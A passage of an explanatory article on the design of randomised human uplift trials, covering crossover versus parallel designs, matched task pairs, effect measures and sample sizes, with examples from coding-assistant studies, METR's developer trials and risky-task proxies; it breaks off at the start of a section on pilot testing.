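# Matched task pairs and crossover designs in human uplift trials: from coding-assistant studies to risky tasks

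## What an uplift trial measures and how it is set up

A human uplift trial measures how much access to AI changes what people can do. Researchers give volunteers a task, randomly assign who may use an AI system, and compare performance with and without it. They have run such trials on software development, legal work and customer service, and on safe stand-ins for hacking and dangerous biology, where the worry is that AI might help someone do harm.

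Uplift is the change that access to AI causes in people's performance on a task, compared with a stated alternative such as internet search. It can be zero or negative, so Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the word a misnomer in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (an RCT is a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets what). Their counterexample is a trial of software developers by the evaluation group METR, in which AI access did not improve performance.

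Organisations also disagree about what "uplift" covers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several definitions. The research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses the word for the help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means the difference between one version of a model and the next, which involves no human participants. The paper prefers "treatment effect", the neutral term from medicine. But "uplift" remains in use in policy discussions, so a reader of any uplift figure needs to know who took part and what the alternative to AI was.

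### Two exercises, two hours

Suppose forty volunteers each have two one-hour slots. In exercise A they write a program that reads a list of bank transactions and prints the spending for each month. In exercise B the program reads a list of temperatures and prints the coldest day of each month. Automatic tests check whether a program works. Every volunteer does one exercise in each slot, and may use an AI assistant in one slot but not in the other.

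The condition is what a participant may use during a task, here "AI" or "no AI". The no-AI condition is the control, which researchers compare the AI condition against. Each time slot is a period. The two exercises are a matched task pair if the same person, working without AI, would find them equally hard. A participant's sequence is the exercise and condition assigned for each period, for instance exercise A with AI in the first hour, then exercise B without. Two exercises and two conditions give four possible sequences.

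This is a crossover trial, because each participant works in both conditions in an assigned order. In a parallel trial each participant works in only one, so a parallel version of the example would take one hour and one exercise, with twenty volunteers using AI and twenty working without it.

A crossover trial of AI assistance needs two equally hard exercises, because a programmer who has solved an exercise can't attempt it again as if it were new. Medical crossover trials don't need matched tasks, because a patient with a chronic condition can take one drug for a month and another the next, and the doctor can measure the same thing both times.

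A crossover trial compares each person's time with AI to the same person's time without it, which helps because people differ a lot in speed. Suppose a fast programmer needs 20 minutes without AI and 15 with it, and a slow one needs 60 and 45. AI saves each of them a quarter of the time. But if a parallel trial happens to assign the slow programmer to the AI condition and the fast one to the control, it compares 45 minutes with 20, and AI appears to slow people down. Random assignment evens out such differences only over many participants. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, note that a crossover trial can in theory match a parallel trial's precision with half the participants. It usually needs even fewer, because two measurements on one person tend to differ less than measurements on two people.

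Both designs need random assignment. If volunteers chose whether to use AI, those who chose it might be more skilled or more motivated than the rest, and the comparison would mix those differences with the effect of the tool. For the same reason, the usual analysis groups participants by the condition they were assigned, so a volunteer who was given the AI assistant but never used it still counts under "AI". Uplift measured this way is the effect of having access to AI, which will be smaller than the effect of using it skillfully if many participants ignore the tool or use it badly.

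### Time, success and steps

Researchers usually record one or more of three outcomes: how long the task took, whether the participant succeeded, and how many steps of the task the participant completed. With invented numbers, the forty volunteers might produce this:

| Outcome | AI | No AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time of those who finished | 30 minutes | 40 minutes | Ratio of times: 0.75 |
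| Working program within the hour | 30 of 40 (75%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | Risk ratio: 1.25; difference: 15 percentage points |
| Steps completed, out of five | 4.2 | 3.6 | Difference: 0.6 steps; ratio of means: 1.17 |

A time ratio of 0.75 means that the work took a quarter less time with AI. Time is a good outcome when nearly everybody finishes. Here ten volunteers with AI and sixteen without it ran out of time. The averages leave them out, so the ratio compares only those who finished, and AI affected who finished. The researchers could count each unfinished attempt as 60 minutes, which gives averages of 37.5 minutes with AI and 48 without it, a ratio of 0.78, but those volunteers would have needed at least 60 minutes and possibly more.

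Measuring success or failure avoids that problem. Dividing the two success rates gives the risk ratio (the term is used even when the outcome is good), and subtracting them gives a difference in percentage points. If there is no effect, the ratio is 1 and the difference is 0. Both numbers are useful because a risk ratio of 0.75 could describe a fall from 80% to 60% or from 4% to 3%, as Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) point out in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of a handbook for reviewers of medical trials.

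They also note that the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the control group's success rate. If 60% succeed without AI, the highest possible ratio is 1.67. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* says AISI reported that AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for a hazardous virology procedure than the internet alone did. If that is a risk ratio, at most about a fifth of the internet-only group can have succeeded. The same ratio would fit a rise from 20% to nearly 100%, or a much smaller rise from 1% to almost 5%.

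The ratio of assisted to unassisted performance requires dividing by zero when nobody in the control group succeeds. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes this ratio as the main measure for dangerous tasks and treats an infinite value as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest scrutiny. That seems to give too much weight to small samples. If one person in forty succeeds with AI and none in forty without, the ratio is infinite because of one person. The usual correction in medicine, described by Higgins and colleagues, adds one half to each count of successes and failures, which gives a ratio of 3 for the same result. The difference in observed success rates is 2.5 percentage points whichever ratio is used. When successes are this rare, the raw counts are more informative than any ratio.

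Counting completed steps provides information about participants who don't finish the task. In the example, the five steps might be reading the file, handling missing entries, sorting by month, calculating the figures and printing them. Several practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed favoured measuring sub-tasks for this reason. The weakness is that steps differ in difficulty and importance, and a program that completes only the first four steps doesn't print any results.

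All of these figures are estimates and need a confidence interval. A 95% interval is a range that researchers compute by a method which, over many repetitions of the trial, would capture the true effect 95 times in 100. Suppose the success rates in the table had come from a parallel trial with eighty different people, forty in each condition. The interval around the 15-point difference would run from roughly −5 to +35 points, so the data would fit a slight harm as well as a very large benefit. (For a crossover trial the calculation also has to use the fact that the results come in pairs.)

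*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating such a result. For the parallel version, the completed template would read roughly as follows: among eighty volunteer programmers, one hour's access to an AI assistant raised the share who produced a working program by an estimated 15 percentage points (95% interval −5 to +35), compared with web search and documentation, and any claim about other people or harder programs needs more evidence. The paper recommends treating any claim that doesn't fit the template as a possible overreach.

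### Why laboratories and governments test risky tasks this way

AI developers have made promises that can be checked only by a comparison between people. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, OpenAI promises to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, meaning help beyond what the novices would otherwise have had. Anthropic promises to identify models that would "significantly help" individuals deploy weapons of mass destruction, and Google promises to track assistance with serious cyberattacks.

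Cheaper safety tests, such as benchmarks and red-teaming, don't show whether a real person could act on a model's output, or whether the same person could have got as far with a search engine. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that the model answers with no human user involved. In red-teaming, testers try to draw harmful output from a model and typically stop once they get it.

Governments also want to know which users get the help. AISI commissioned a trial from RAND because it didn't know how the risk from AI-assisted hacking was spread across attackers, particularly those below expert level. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the randomised trial, in which 157 participants worked on cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Testing the model alone could not have answered AISI's question, because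 the answer depends on the user's skill.

Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon or break into a hospital's network, so they use a proxy task, a safe task that requires similar skills. The trial can't check whether its results carry over to the hazardous task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing a proxy by how well performance on it predicts performance on other, similar tasks. That would identify poor proxies, but the last step, from safe tasks to the dangerous one, would remain a matter of judgement. A practitioner working on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Another warned that a study has to pick one route to harm, and that finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others. The participants are also proxies, since students and professionals stand in for attackers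 who can't be recruited and whose motives differ from theirs.

The control group in these trials normally keeps internet access. A would-be attacker without AI still has a search engine, so removing it would lower the control group's score and inflate the measured uplift. The AI group needs the internet too, so that AI is the only difference between the conditions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial with 153 novices, firewalls blocked all known chatbots and AI search summaries for the control group but left it search engines, databases and online textbooks.

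As that list of blocked tools suggests, "internet without AI" is becoming an artificial condition. Ordinary search now includes AI, and control participants can easily cheat by opening an AI tool in another browser tab, whereas patients in a drug trial can seldom get the drug by themselves. Control conditions also differ between studies. Paskov and colleagues found that some studies allowed only basic search or non-AI tools, while others gave the control group human experts or alternative software. Any of these can be right for some purpose, but two uplift figures with different controls aren't comparable.

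### The state of the field

The same interviews give the best available description of who runs uplift trials and how. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people with experience of such studies and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025, covering 16 distinct studies. Fifteen were randomised trials with at least two arms (an arm is a group whose members all get the same assignment), one with access to AI and one without. Of the 16 studies, six dealt mainly with biology or biological risk, and seven were meant, at least in part, to find out whether AI could enable the worst kinds of misuse. Nine had been published, four were under review, and the teams did not expect to publish the other three, for proprietary or security reasons.

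The interviewees were mostly American and only one worked at an AI company, so developers' internal trials are probably underrepresented. Still, these studies tend to be small, with sample sizes from under 20 to nearly 5,000 and a median of 110. A trial of median size, split evenly, would have 55 people per condition. With the success rates from the programming example, the interval would still run from about −2 to +32 points.

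Rare successes are even harder to study. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests at least 100 people in the AI group as a starting point for detecting an effect that occurs about 1% of the time. With 100 people, the chance of seeing at least one success is about 63%, and with 55 it is about 42%. The same paper calls such measurements expensive and time-consuming, so recruiting more people is often impractical.

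A crossover trial with matched tasks is attractive because it gets two results from every volunteer. Such trials are easy to set up for coding studies because exercises are harmless and plentiful, an hour is often long enough, and most people make some progress. A team studying a risky task may have only one usable proxy task, which takes weeks and which hardly anyone completes. It is therefore far from clear that a method developed on coding tasks can be used where the tasks are dangerous, rare and unequal.

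## Choosing what to randomise: people, tasks or order

A researcher with forty volunteers can randomise people, tasks or order. Randomising people, as in the parallel trial, determines who gets AI. To randomise tasks, the researcher asks each volunteer to list work they were already going to do, then tosses a coin for each task to decide whether they may use AI on it. In the crossover trial, everyone does two set tasks, one with AI and one without, and the researcher randomises which condition comes first.

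Randomising people is the simplest choice. It needs only one task, it suits work that takes weeks, and no participant's work with AI can affect their work without it. Randomising tasks lets researchers study real work, and it needs no matched task pair, because random assignment of a few hundred tasks spreads the hard ones roughly evenly across the two conditions. Randomising order lets researchers control the tasks and still compare each person with themselves, but they have to build two equally hard tasks. Whether building them is worthwhile depends mostly on how many fewer participants the trial then needs.

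### How many participants each design needs

A volunteer's time on a task can be modelled as the sum of a personal level, the effect of AI if they have it, and noise. The personal level is whatever makes some people reliably faster than others. The noise is everything else that varies from one task to the next for the same person, such as a lucky first idea or a knack for that particular exercise. B is the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of the personal level between people, and W is the variance of the noise within a person.

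In a parallel trial with N participants, each condition has N/2 people, and their times vary by B + W. Averaging over N/2 people divides that by N/2, so each condition's average has a variance of 2(B + W)/N. The estimated effect is the difference between the two averages. Variances of independent quantities add up even when one subtracts the quantities, so the estimate has a variance of

4(B + W)/N.

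In a crossover trial the researcher subtracts each person's time with AI from the same person's time without it. The personal level is part of both times and cancels. Two helpings of noise remain, with a variance of 2W, and averaging over all N people gives

2W/N.

The ratio of the parallel trial's variance to the crossover's is 2(B + W)/W. The parallel trial therefore needs 2/(1 − r) times as many participants for the same precision, where r = B/(B + W) is the share of the total variance that comes from stable differences between people. Even if there are no such differences (r = 0), the parallel trial needs twice as many participants, because each supplies one result instead of two. If r = 0.5, it needs four times as many.

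Suppose times have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, r is 0.5, and AI saves 10 minutes on average. A parallel trial with forty volunteers would give a 95% interval of about −2 to 22 minutes saved, so it could easily miss the effect. A crossover with the same number of volunteers would give an interval of about 4 to 16 minutes.

This comparison slightly favours the crossover, because its volunteers work for two hours and the others for one. A fairer comparison is with a parallel trial in which each person does both tasks in the same condition. That trial needs (1 + r)/(1 − r) times as many participants as the crossover. The table gives the sample sizes it would need to match a crossover with forty people.

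| r | Parallel trial, one task each | Parallel trial, two tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 107 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 160 | 120 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 360 |

For equal hours of work, the crossover has no advantage when r = 0 and a large one when people differ a lot. Whether to compare the designs per hour or per recruit depends on which is scarcer.

This assumes no carryover, meaning that what a person used in the first hour doesn't affect how they do in the second. It also assumes that AI helps everybody equally. If it helps some people more than others, that variation adds uncertainty to both designs and reduces the crossover's advantage. And r is probably lower for two coding exercises than for two blood-pressure readings from one patient, because a person can be good at one exercise and bad at the other, and that difference counts as noise in the formula.

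### Randomising people

An early trial of a coding assistant used the parallel design. In 2022 Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers and randomly gave 45 of them GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggested code as they typed. Everyone had to write the same small web server, and twelve automatic tests decided when it worked. Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without, a cut of 55.8%, with a 95% interval from 21% to 89%. (The paper calls this "55.8% faster", but someone who needs 44% of the time is working more than twice as fast.)

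That interval is wide partly because of the between-person variance in the formula. Only 35 people in each group finished, and four programmers in the control group needed more than 300 minutes. A crossover would have removed any spread that came from stable differences in skill, but it would have needed a second program exactly as hard as the web server. The averages leave out the ten people with Copilot and fifteen without it who never finished. The tool is long out of date, so the trial is now more useful as an example of a design than as evidence about AI.

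People-level trials can run for months, unlike a two-hour session, but it is hard to keep a control group away from AI for that long. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that recruited researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents (AI systems that write and run code by themselves) and gave a random 400 of them two months of access to Claude Code. Within half a year, this group began 14% more empirical studies than the control group but didn't submit or post any more papers. Of the researchers with free access, 34% used AI for data cleaning, compared with 25% of the control group, so the offer changed that habit for about nine people in a hundred. The trial measured the effect of a free subscription when anyone could buy one. The effect of having AI rather than none could be much larger.

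Ordinary work over several months also gives the researcher no fixed task to time, so trials of this kind usually count output instead. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises a randomised trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large firm as showing an average productivity gain of 26%, but the trial measured the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. That number could rise with AI simply because developers split the same work into smaller pieces. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) make this objection to several field studies in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, and they designed METR's first trial to avoid the problem by defining each task before randomising it.

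### Randomising tasks

METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour for work they already wanted to do.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split anything longer than two hours into smaller tasks. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After the forecast, a simulated coin toss assigned the task to the AI or the no-AI condition. (METR had randomised 25 early tasks differently, and leaving those out made little difference.) When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with the early-2025 models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their own working time, including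 time spent on corrections after another developer had reviewed the code.

They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed that it had cut it by about 20%. Outside experts did no better: economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers one of 38%. This is a strong argument for running trials at all, since people who had just spent weeks using the tools got the direction of the effect wrong. (Participants in the Copilot trial erred the other way and guessed a 35% gain.)

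The forecasts also did useful work in the analysis. A plain comparison of averages has tasks taking 34% longer with AI, but by chance the AI tasks were somewhat harder. Developers had forecast 116 minutes without AI for those tasks and 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this by fitting the equation

log(time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast without AI) + noise,

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The logarithms turn proportional changes into additions, which makes sense if AI changes times by a percentage instead of a fixed number of minutes. For two tasks with the same forecast, the time with AI divided by the time without is e to the power b. An estimate of b near 0.17 gives a ratio of 1.19, which is the 19%.

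Correcting for the forecasts can't bias the result, because the developers made them before the tasks were randomised. It also removes a lot of noise. The correlation between forecast and actual times was around 0.6, so the forecasts accounted for more than a third of the variation. A crossover researcher could also ask volunteers for a time forecast on each set task before telling them their condition.

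Once the equation included the forecasts, knowing which developer had done a task added very little. Slow developers presumably forecast longer times for themselves, so the forecasts already contain much of the difference between people. The finding therefore doesn't settle how large r is for set programming tasks, or how many participants a crossover would save.

METR checked many of the ways the 19% slowdown could be wrong, and none of the following problems looks large enough to reverse the result. Developers chose the order of their tasks, so they could have saved their best hours for working without AI, though none reported doing so. They used AI against the rules in 3 of the 54 no-AI recordings that METR examined. They also left unfinished seven no-AI tasks and six AI tasks that they had committed to, but those who finished all their tasks showed a slowdown of 21%.

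The number of developers is a more serious limit. The study randomised 246 tasks, but the same 16 people did all of them. More tasks would have given a better estimate for those 16 but no information about other programmers. The interval widened somewhat when METR's analysis allowed for chance in the selection of developers as well as tasks. That analysis still treats the 16 as a random sample from a larger group, which they weren't. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to people who know their code less well, to smaller projects or to later models.

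Comparing the 19% slowdown with the Copilot trial's 55.8% cut calls for the same caution, because the trials differed in their tools, people and tasks as well as in what they randomised. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed research on coding assistants and found 187 distinct measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study used five of them. They conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support a simple answer that holds across contexts.

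### When developers won't give up AI

In August 2025, METR began a repeat with newer tools, covering 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they no longer trust the design to measure the effect of AI. The estimated change in task time with AI was −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%).

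A minus sign here means less time. A task that takes an hour without AI would take about 49 minutes at −18%, and about 71 minutes at the +19% of the first trial. The original group's estimate therefore moved by 37 percentage points in AI's favour, although both new intervals include zero. The sign is easy to misread because METR describes the new result as "a speedup of -18%", which literally means a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, says that the repeat left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged", apparently because it misread −18% as another slowdown of about the same size.

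The estimates probably understate how much AI helps because developers withheld some tasks. When METR asked them, 30% to 50% said they were not submitting some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. This also happened on a smaller scale in the first trial. A participant's post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, describes withholding tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

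For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four, which is 23% overall. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial to be sure of having AI for them, the trial will find a saving of about 5%. The other six are still randomised fairly, so this result is valid for them, but it doesn't estimate the saving across all the developer's work.

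*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis by a blogger, TFD (2026), gives a rough idea of how far off METR's numbers were. AI cut task times by 6% over the whole sample, and by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that it would save at least an hour. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the best results in the data, which raised the saving to about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour AI and doesn't present 20% as a best guess. The true saving could still be higher, because the data contain no information about tasks that nobody submitted, and these could include much larger savings, such as a task cut from twenty hours to two (90%).

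Some developers also declined to take part at all. More of them than before said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged people. Some who did take part were less likely to finish a task if it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

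### What set tasks would solve

METR listed six other ways to study the question. Three involve no random assignment of people or tasks: analysing records of how developers use AI, surveying developers, and testing how well agents complete tasks alone. METR staff have since tried the first two. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled the output of researchers there. Others at METR dispute that conclusion. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, while median estimates of the gain in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR doubts the gains were this large, partly because participants in its first trial had overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage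 points.

The other three ideas are experiments. METR could run shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer people drop out or break the rules. It could randomise developers instead of tasks. Nobody would then have a reason to save particular tasks for AI, but METR expects that even more developers would refuse to take part. It also notes that this design is worse at detecting effects, as the variance formula implies. Or it could give everyone a fixed task. METR mentions this only for comparing people with and without AI, but a researcher with two fixed tasks could also run a crossover.

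In a crossover with set tasks, participants would have no say in what they work on, so they could not withhold tasks. They also could not pick different kinds of work to suit AI, which some of METR's developers said they had begun to do. Assigning the order stops people from saving their best hours for one condition. Time is also easier to measure if participants can do no other work while an agent runs. Automatic tests can hold work in both conditions to the same minimum standard, whereas some developers in METR's repeat study said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI.

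A crossover would not solve the problem of people who refuse to work without AI. Every participant has to spend one period without it, and anyone who finds that intolerable won't sign up, or will leave when the period comes. Leaving is especially damaging in a crossover, because a person with only one result provides no difference to average. Giving up AI for an hour is easier than giving it up for half of one's work over several months, and good pay would persuade some people. But those who remain unwilling are likely to be the ones who rely on AI most, so a crossover would still tend to miss the participants with the largest gains.

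None of the three designs can measure what people could do before they got used to AI. Becker and colleagues raised the possibility that developers' skills fade as they rely on the tools. If so, a trial would find growing uplift even if the AI-assisted results stayed the same, because the no-AI results would be getting worse. The trial would correctly measure what would happen if the developers lost AI tomorrow, but readers could easily mistake the growing uplift for progress in the tools.

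Set tasks also lose some realism. METR's developers were working on code they had known for years, and that familiarity, which a set task can't reproduce, seems to be part of why AI slowed them down. Becker and colleagues also criticise the Copilot trial's web server task as unlike most software work and probably similar to code in the model's training data, which would favour AI. A researcher who chooses the tasks can make either mistake without noticing, whereas tasks that developers bring come from their actual work.

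METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later pilot in which nobody had to work without AI. The pilot randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program for training an AI model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot measured how fast the program ran, not whether someone had finished, so the comparison can include slow participants, whom the Copilot trial left out.

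Giving one group a new model and the other an older one should make recruitment much easier than asking one group to work without AI. But the trial then measures uplift over the older model, and estimating uplift over no AI requires another trial with a no-AI condition. Uplift over the older model may be all a company needs to know when deciding whether to adopt the new one. A government that wants to know whether AI lets novices do something dangerous still needs participants who will attempt the task without AI.

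## Building two tasks of equal difficulty and checking them in a pilot

The exercises in a matched task pair are equally difficult without AI, but AI may still improve performance on one by a larger proportion than on the other.

### Equal difficulty without equal help

Suppose the bank and temperature exercises from the earlier example each take a typical volunteer 40 minutes without AI. With AI, the bank exercise takes 20 minutes and the temperature exercise takes 36. AI then seems to halve the time of volunteers who use it on the bank exercise, but to save only a tenth for those who use it on the temperature exercise. The geometric mean of the two time ratios is 0.67 (the square root of 0.5 × 0.9), a saving of about a third. That average is correct for this pair, but AI doesn't save a third of the time on either exercise, and the saving on another exercise could be far from a third.

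Now suppose AI cuts the bank exercise from 40 minutes to 30 and the temperature exercise from 60 to 45. The exercises are unequally difficult, but AI saves a quarter of the time on both. Unequal difficulty is a less serious problem than unequal help, because it cancels from the average if the researcher spreads the exercises evenly over the two conditions, as the next section explains. Unequal help can't cancel because it is part of the effect the trial measures.

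*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a 2023 trial with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. The AI model GPT-4 gave very unequal help on two sets of tasks that the firm's senior staff had designed and that were meant to be similarly complex. One set, about inventing and marketing a new shoe, suited GPT-4. The other was a business case in which consultants had to decide which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. GPT-4 tended to get the case wrong because the spreadsheet looked complete but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer.

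Each consultant worked on one set, with or without GPT-4. On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and got better marks. On the brand case, 84.5% of consultants without AI answered correctly, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who also had a short introduction to prompting it. The paper calls this uneven boundary between what AI does well and badly a "jagged technological frontier".

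The trial shows that such pairs exist but not how common they are. The researchers ran pretests until they had one set of tasks within GPT-4's abilities and one beyond them, and the set where AI did harm consisted of a single case. They relied on the designers' judgement that the two sets were comparable. The results can't confirm that judgement, because no consultant did both sets and the scoring differed. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a current model might well solve the brand case.

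Help from AI can also differ between tasks that look much more alike than these. Russell, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI*, gave 20 young adults several short tasks with and without Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft Word. Copilot made writing a poem feel much less demanding, but it made no detectable difference to how demanding people found a two-paragraph reflection on a favourite film or album. A researcher who wanted two short pieces of personal writing could easily have paired these tasks.

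The difficulty of an exercise without AI changes slowly, but a new model may solve an exercise that the previous one couldn't. A team that reuses its pair with a newer model can therefore keep its evidence that the exercises are equally difficult, but has to check again that the AI helps equally with both. One simple check is to have the AI attempt both exercises many times with no human involved. If it solves one exercise in nine runs out of ten and the other in one run out of ten, it probably won't help participants equally with both, however similar the exercises look.

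### What researchers have matched

An obvious way to match programming exercises is to measure the code they require. Basha, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Inclusive AI-Driven Development*, asked 39 students to write two Python programs, one with the AI coding tool Windsurf and one with the internet but no AI. One program collected details of upcoming film events from a website, and the other watched a folder and logged changes to its files. The researchers revised both exercises until they needed similar numbers of lines and had similar cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent routes through a program that rises with every "if" and every loop. Pilot participants also rated the exercises as similar in difficulty.

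In the study itself, the website program took 66 minutes on average and the folder program took 47. On a demanding set of automatic tests, the website programs passed about 10% and the folder programs about 49%. Combining the study's separate averages for men and women gives these times:

| Exercise | Internet only | AI | Ratio of times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website program | 75 minutes | 55 minutes | 0.73 |
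| Folder program | 48 minutes | 46 minutes | 0.96 |

Without AI, one exercise took about one and a half times as long as the other, though the two were meant to be equally difficult. AI may also have helped more with one than the other, since it saved 27% of the time (20 minutes) on the website program and 4% (2 minutes) on the folder program. This second difference is much less certain, because each average comes from only about twenty people and the gap could be chance.

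Line counts and complexity probably failed here because they describe the finished program. They don't measure the time someone spends working out how a web page is laid out or why borrowed code won't run.

White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, could control difficulty more tightly because their 20 students only had to read code and answer questions about it. The team wrote six pieces of Java, two of about 30 lines, two of about 45 and two of about 70. They controlled cyclomatic complexity, avoided specialist vocabulary and used only features that the students' courses had covered. Each student read one piece of each length with Google's Gemini and the other without AI, so each piece had to match only the other piece of the same length. The analysis of mental effort also gave each piece its own baseline, so that any remaining differences in difficulty would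 be less likely to be mistaken for an effect of AI.

Even in this study, length was an unreliable guide to difficulty. The researchers measured mental effort by how fast students reacted to a small vibration while they worked. Without AI, effort was lowest on the medium-length pieces, although one would expect the shortest to be the easiest.

Matching by topic is looser, because two tasks on the same topic can differ a lot in difficulty. *In-IDE Code Generation from Natural Language* (2021) describes a study of an early code-generating tool with 14 Python tasks, two in each of seven categories. To make the tasks realistic, the researchers based each one on three to five of the most popular questions on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. In the web category, one task was to build a server and the other a program that fetches data from a blog. In the chart category, one task was to draw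 a scatter plot and the other a figure with three grouped bar charts, which looks like more work.

For longer work, researchers can match the structure of two projects. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that helps developers supervise several AI agents at once. Both conditions allowed AI, so this wasn't an uplift trial of the kind described here, but it had the same matching problem. Sixteen developers worked on a dating app and a shopping app, each with a list of six requested changes. On both lists, two changes affected the same file, two depended on each other and two stood alone. One change on each list also required a decision about how the product should behave. Two developers from outside the study tried the projects beforehand. The projects still had different starting points, with the dating app almost empty and the shopping app partly built.

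Russell and colleagues matched their tasks by type and format. They wrote two versions of each of four kinds of task: a plan for a student retreat or an alumni event, a poem about nature or joy, a reflection on a film or an album, and two sets of reading questions. This is probably the best way to ensure that the AI helps equally with both versions, because it does much the same work on each. It may also match difficulty reasonably well, although some people will have far more to say about films than about albums.

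A pair built in any of these ways still needs checking. The most direct evidence of equal difficulty is how people perform on the two tasks without AI. Asking them how hard the tasks felt is a weak substitute. In the study by Basha and colleagues, pilot ratings failed to reveal that a pair was badly unequal. In the study by White and colleagues, students reacted 11% more slowly when they had AI, a sign of greater mental effort, but their workload ratings didn't change significantly. The developers in METR's study were also wrong about whether AI had saved them time.

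### Similar tasks with separate solutions

The easiest way to make two exercises equally difficult is to change only the surface details between them. The bank and temperature exercises come close to this. Someone who has finished one program could reuse most of it in the other, changing a sum to a minimum. The exercises might be equally hard for people who have done neither, but in a crossover everyone has done one before starting the other.

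This biases the results most when the AI condition comes first. A volunteer who has just watched an AI assistant write the bank program starts the temperature exercise, which is meant to be done without AI, already knowing how the AI would do it. Even if the researcher deletes the old files, the volunteer will remember the approach. AI then appears to help less than it does, because it has also improved the no-AI result.

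Using less similar exercises solves this problem but makes their difficulty harder to match. The web server and the blog program share little code, so finishing one reveals little about how to do the other, but there is also little reason to expect them to take the same time.

A sensible compromise is to keep the demands the same and change the content. The two apps that Long and colleagues used required the same kinds of coordination, but code for matching couples can't be reused to run a shopping basket. Reading tasks are easier still to separate, since understanding one piece of Java doesn't reveal what another does. Tasks that depend on a single insight are the hardest to pair. If the second task uses the same trick, it is trivial for anyone who found it the first time, and if it uses a different trick, its difficulty is unknown.

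A pilot can test whether a pair is too similar. Some people do the temperature exercise after the bank exercise, and others do it after an unrelated exercise of the same length, all without AI. Comparing the groups separates the benefit of having done the bank exercise from the benefit of warming up. If the temperature exercise takes 40 minutes after the unrelated exercise and 20 after the bank exercise, the researcher needs a new pair. Ten people in each group would usually be enough to detect a halving of the time, but not a smaller benefit.

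### What ten people per task can show

Suppose a researcher gives the bank exercise to ten people and the temperature exercise to ten others, all without AI, and the average times are identical. This is weak evidence that the exercises are equally difficult.

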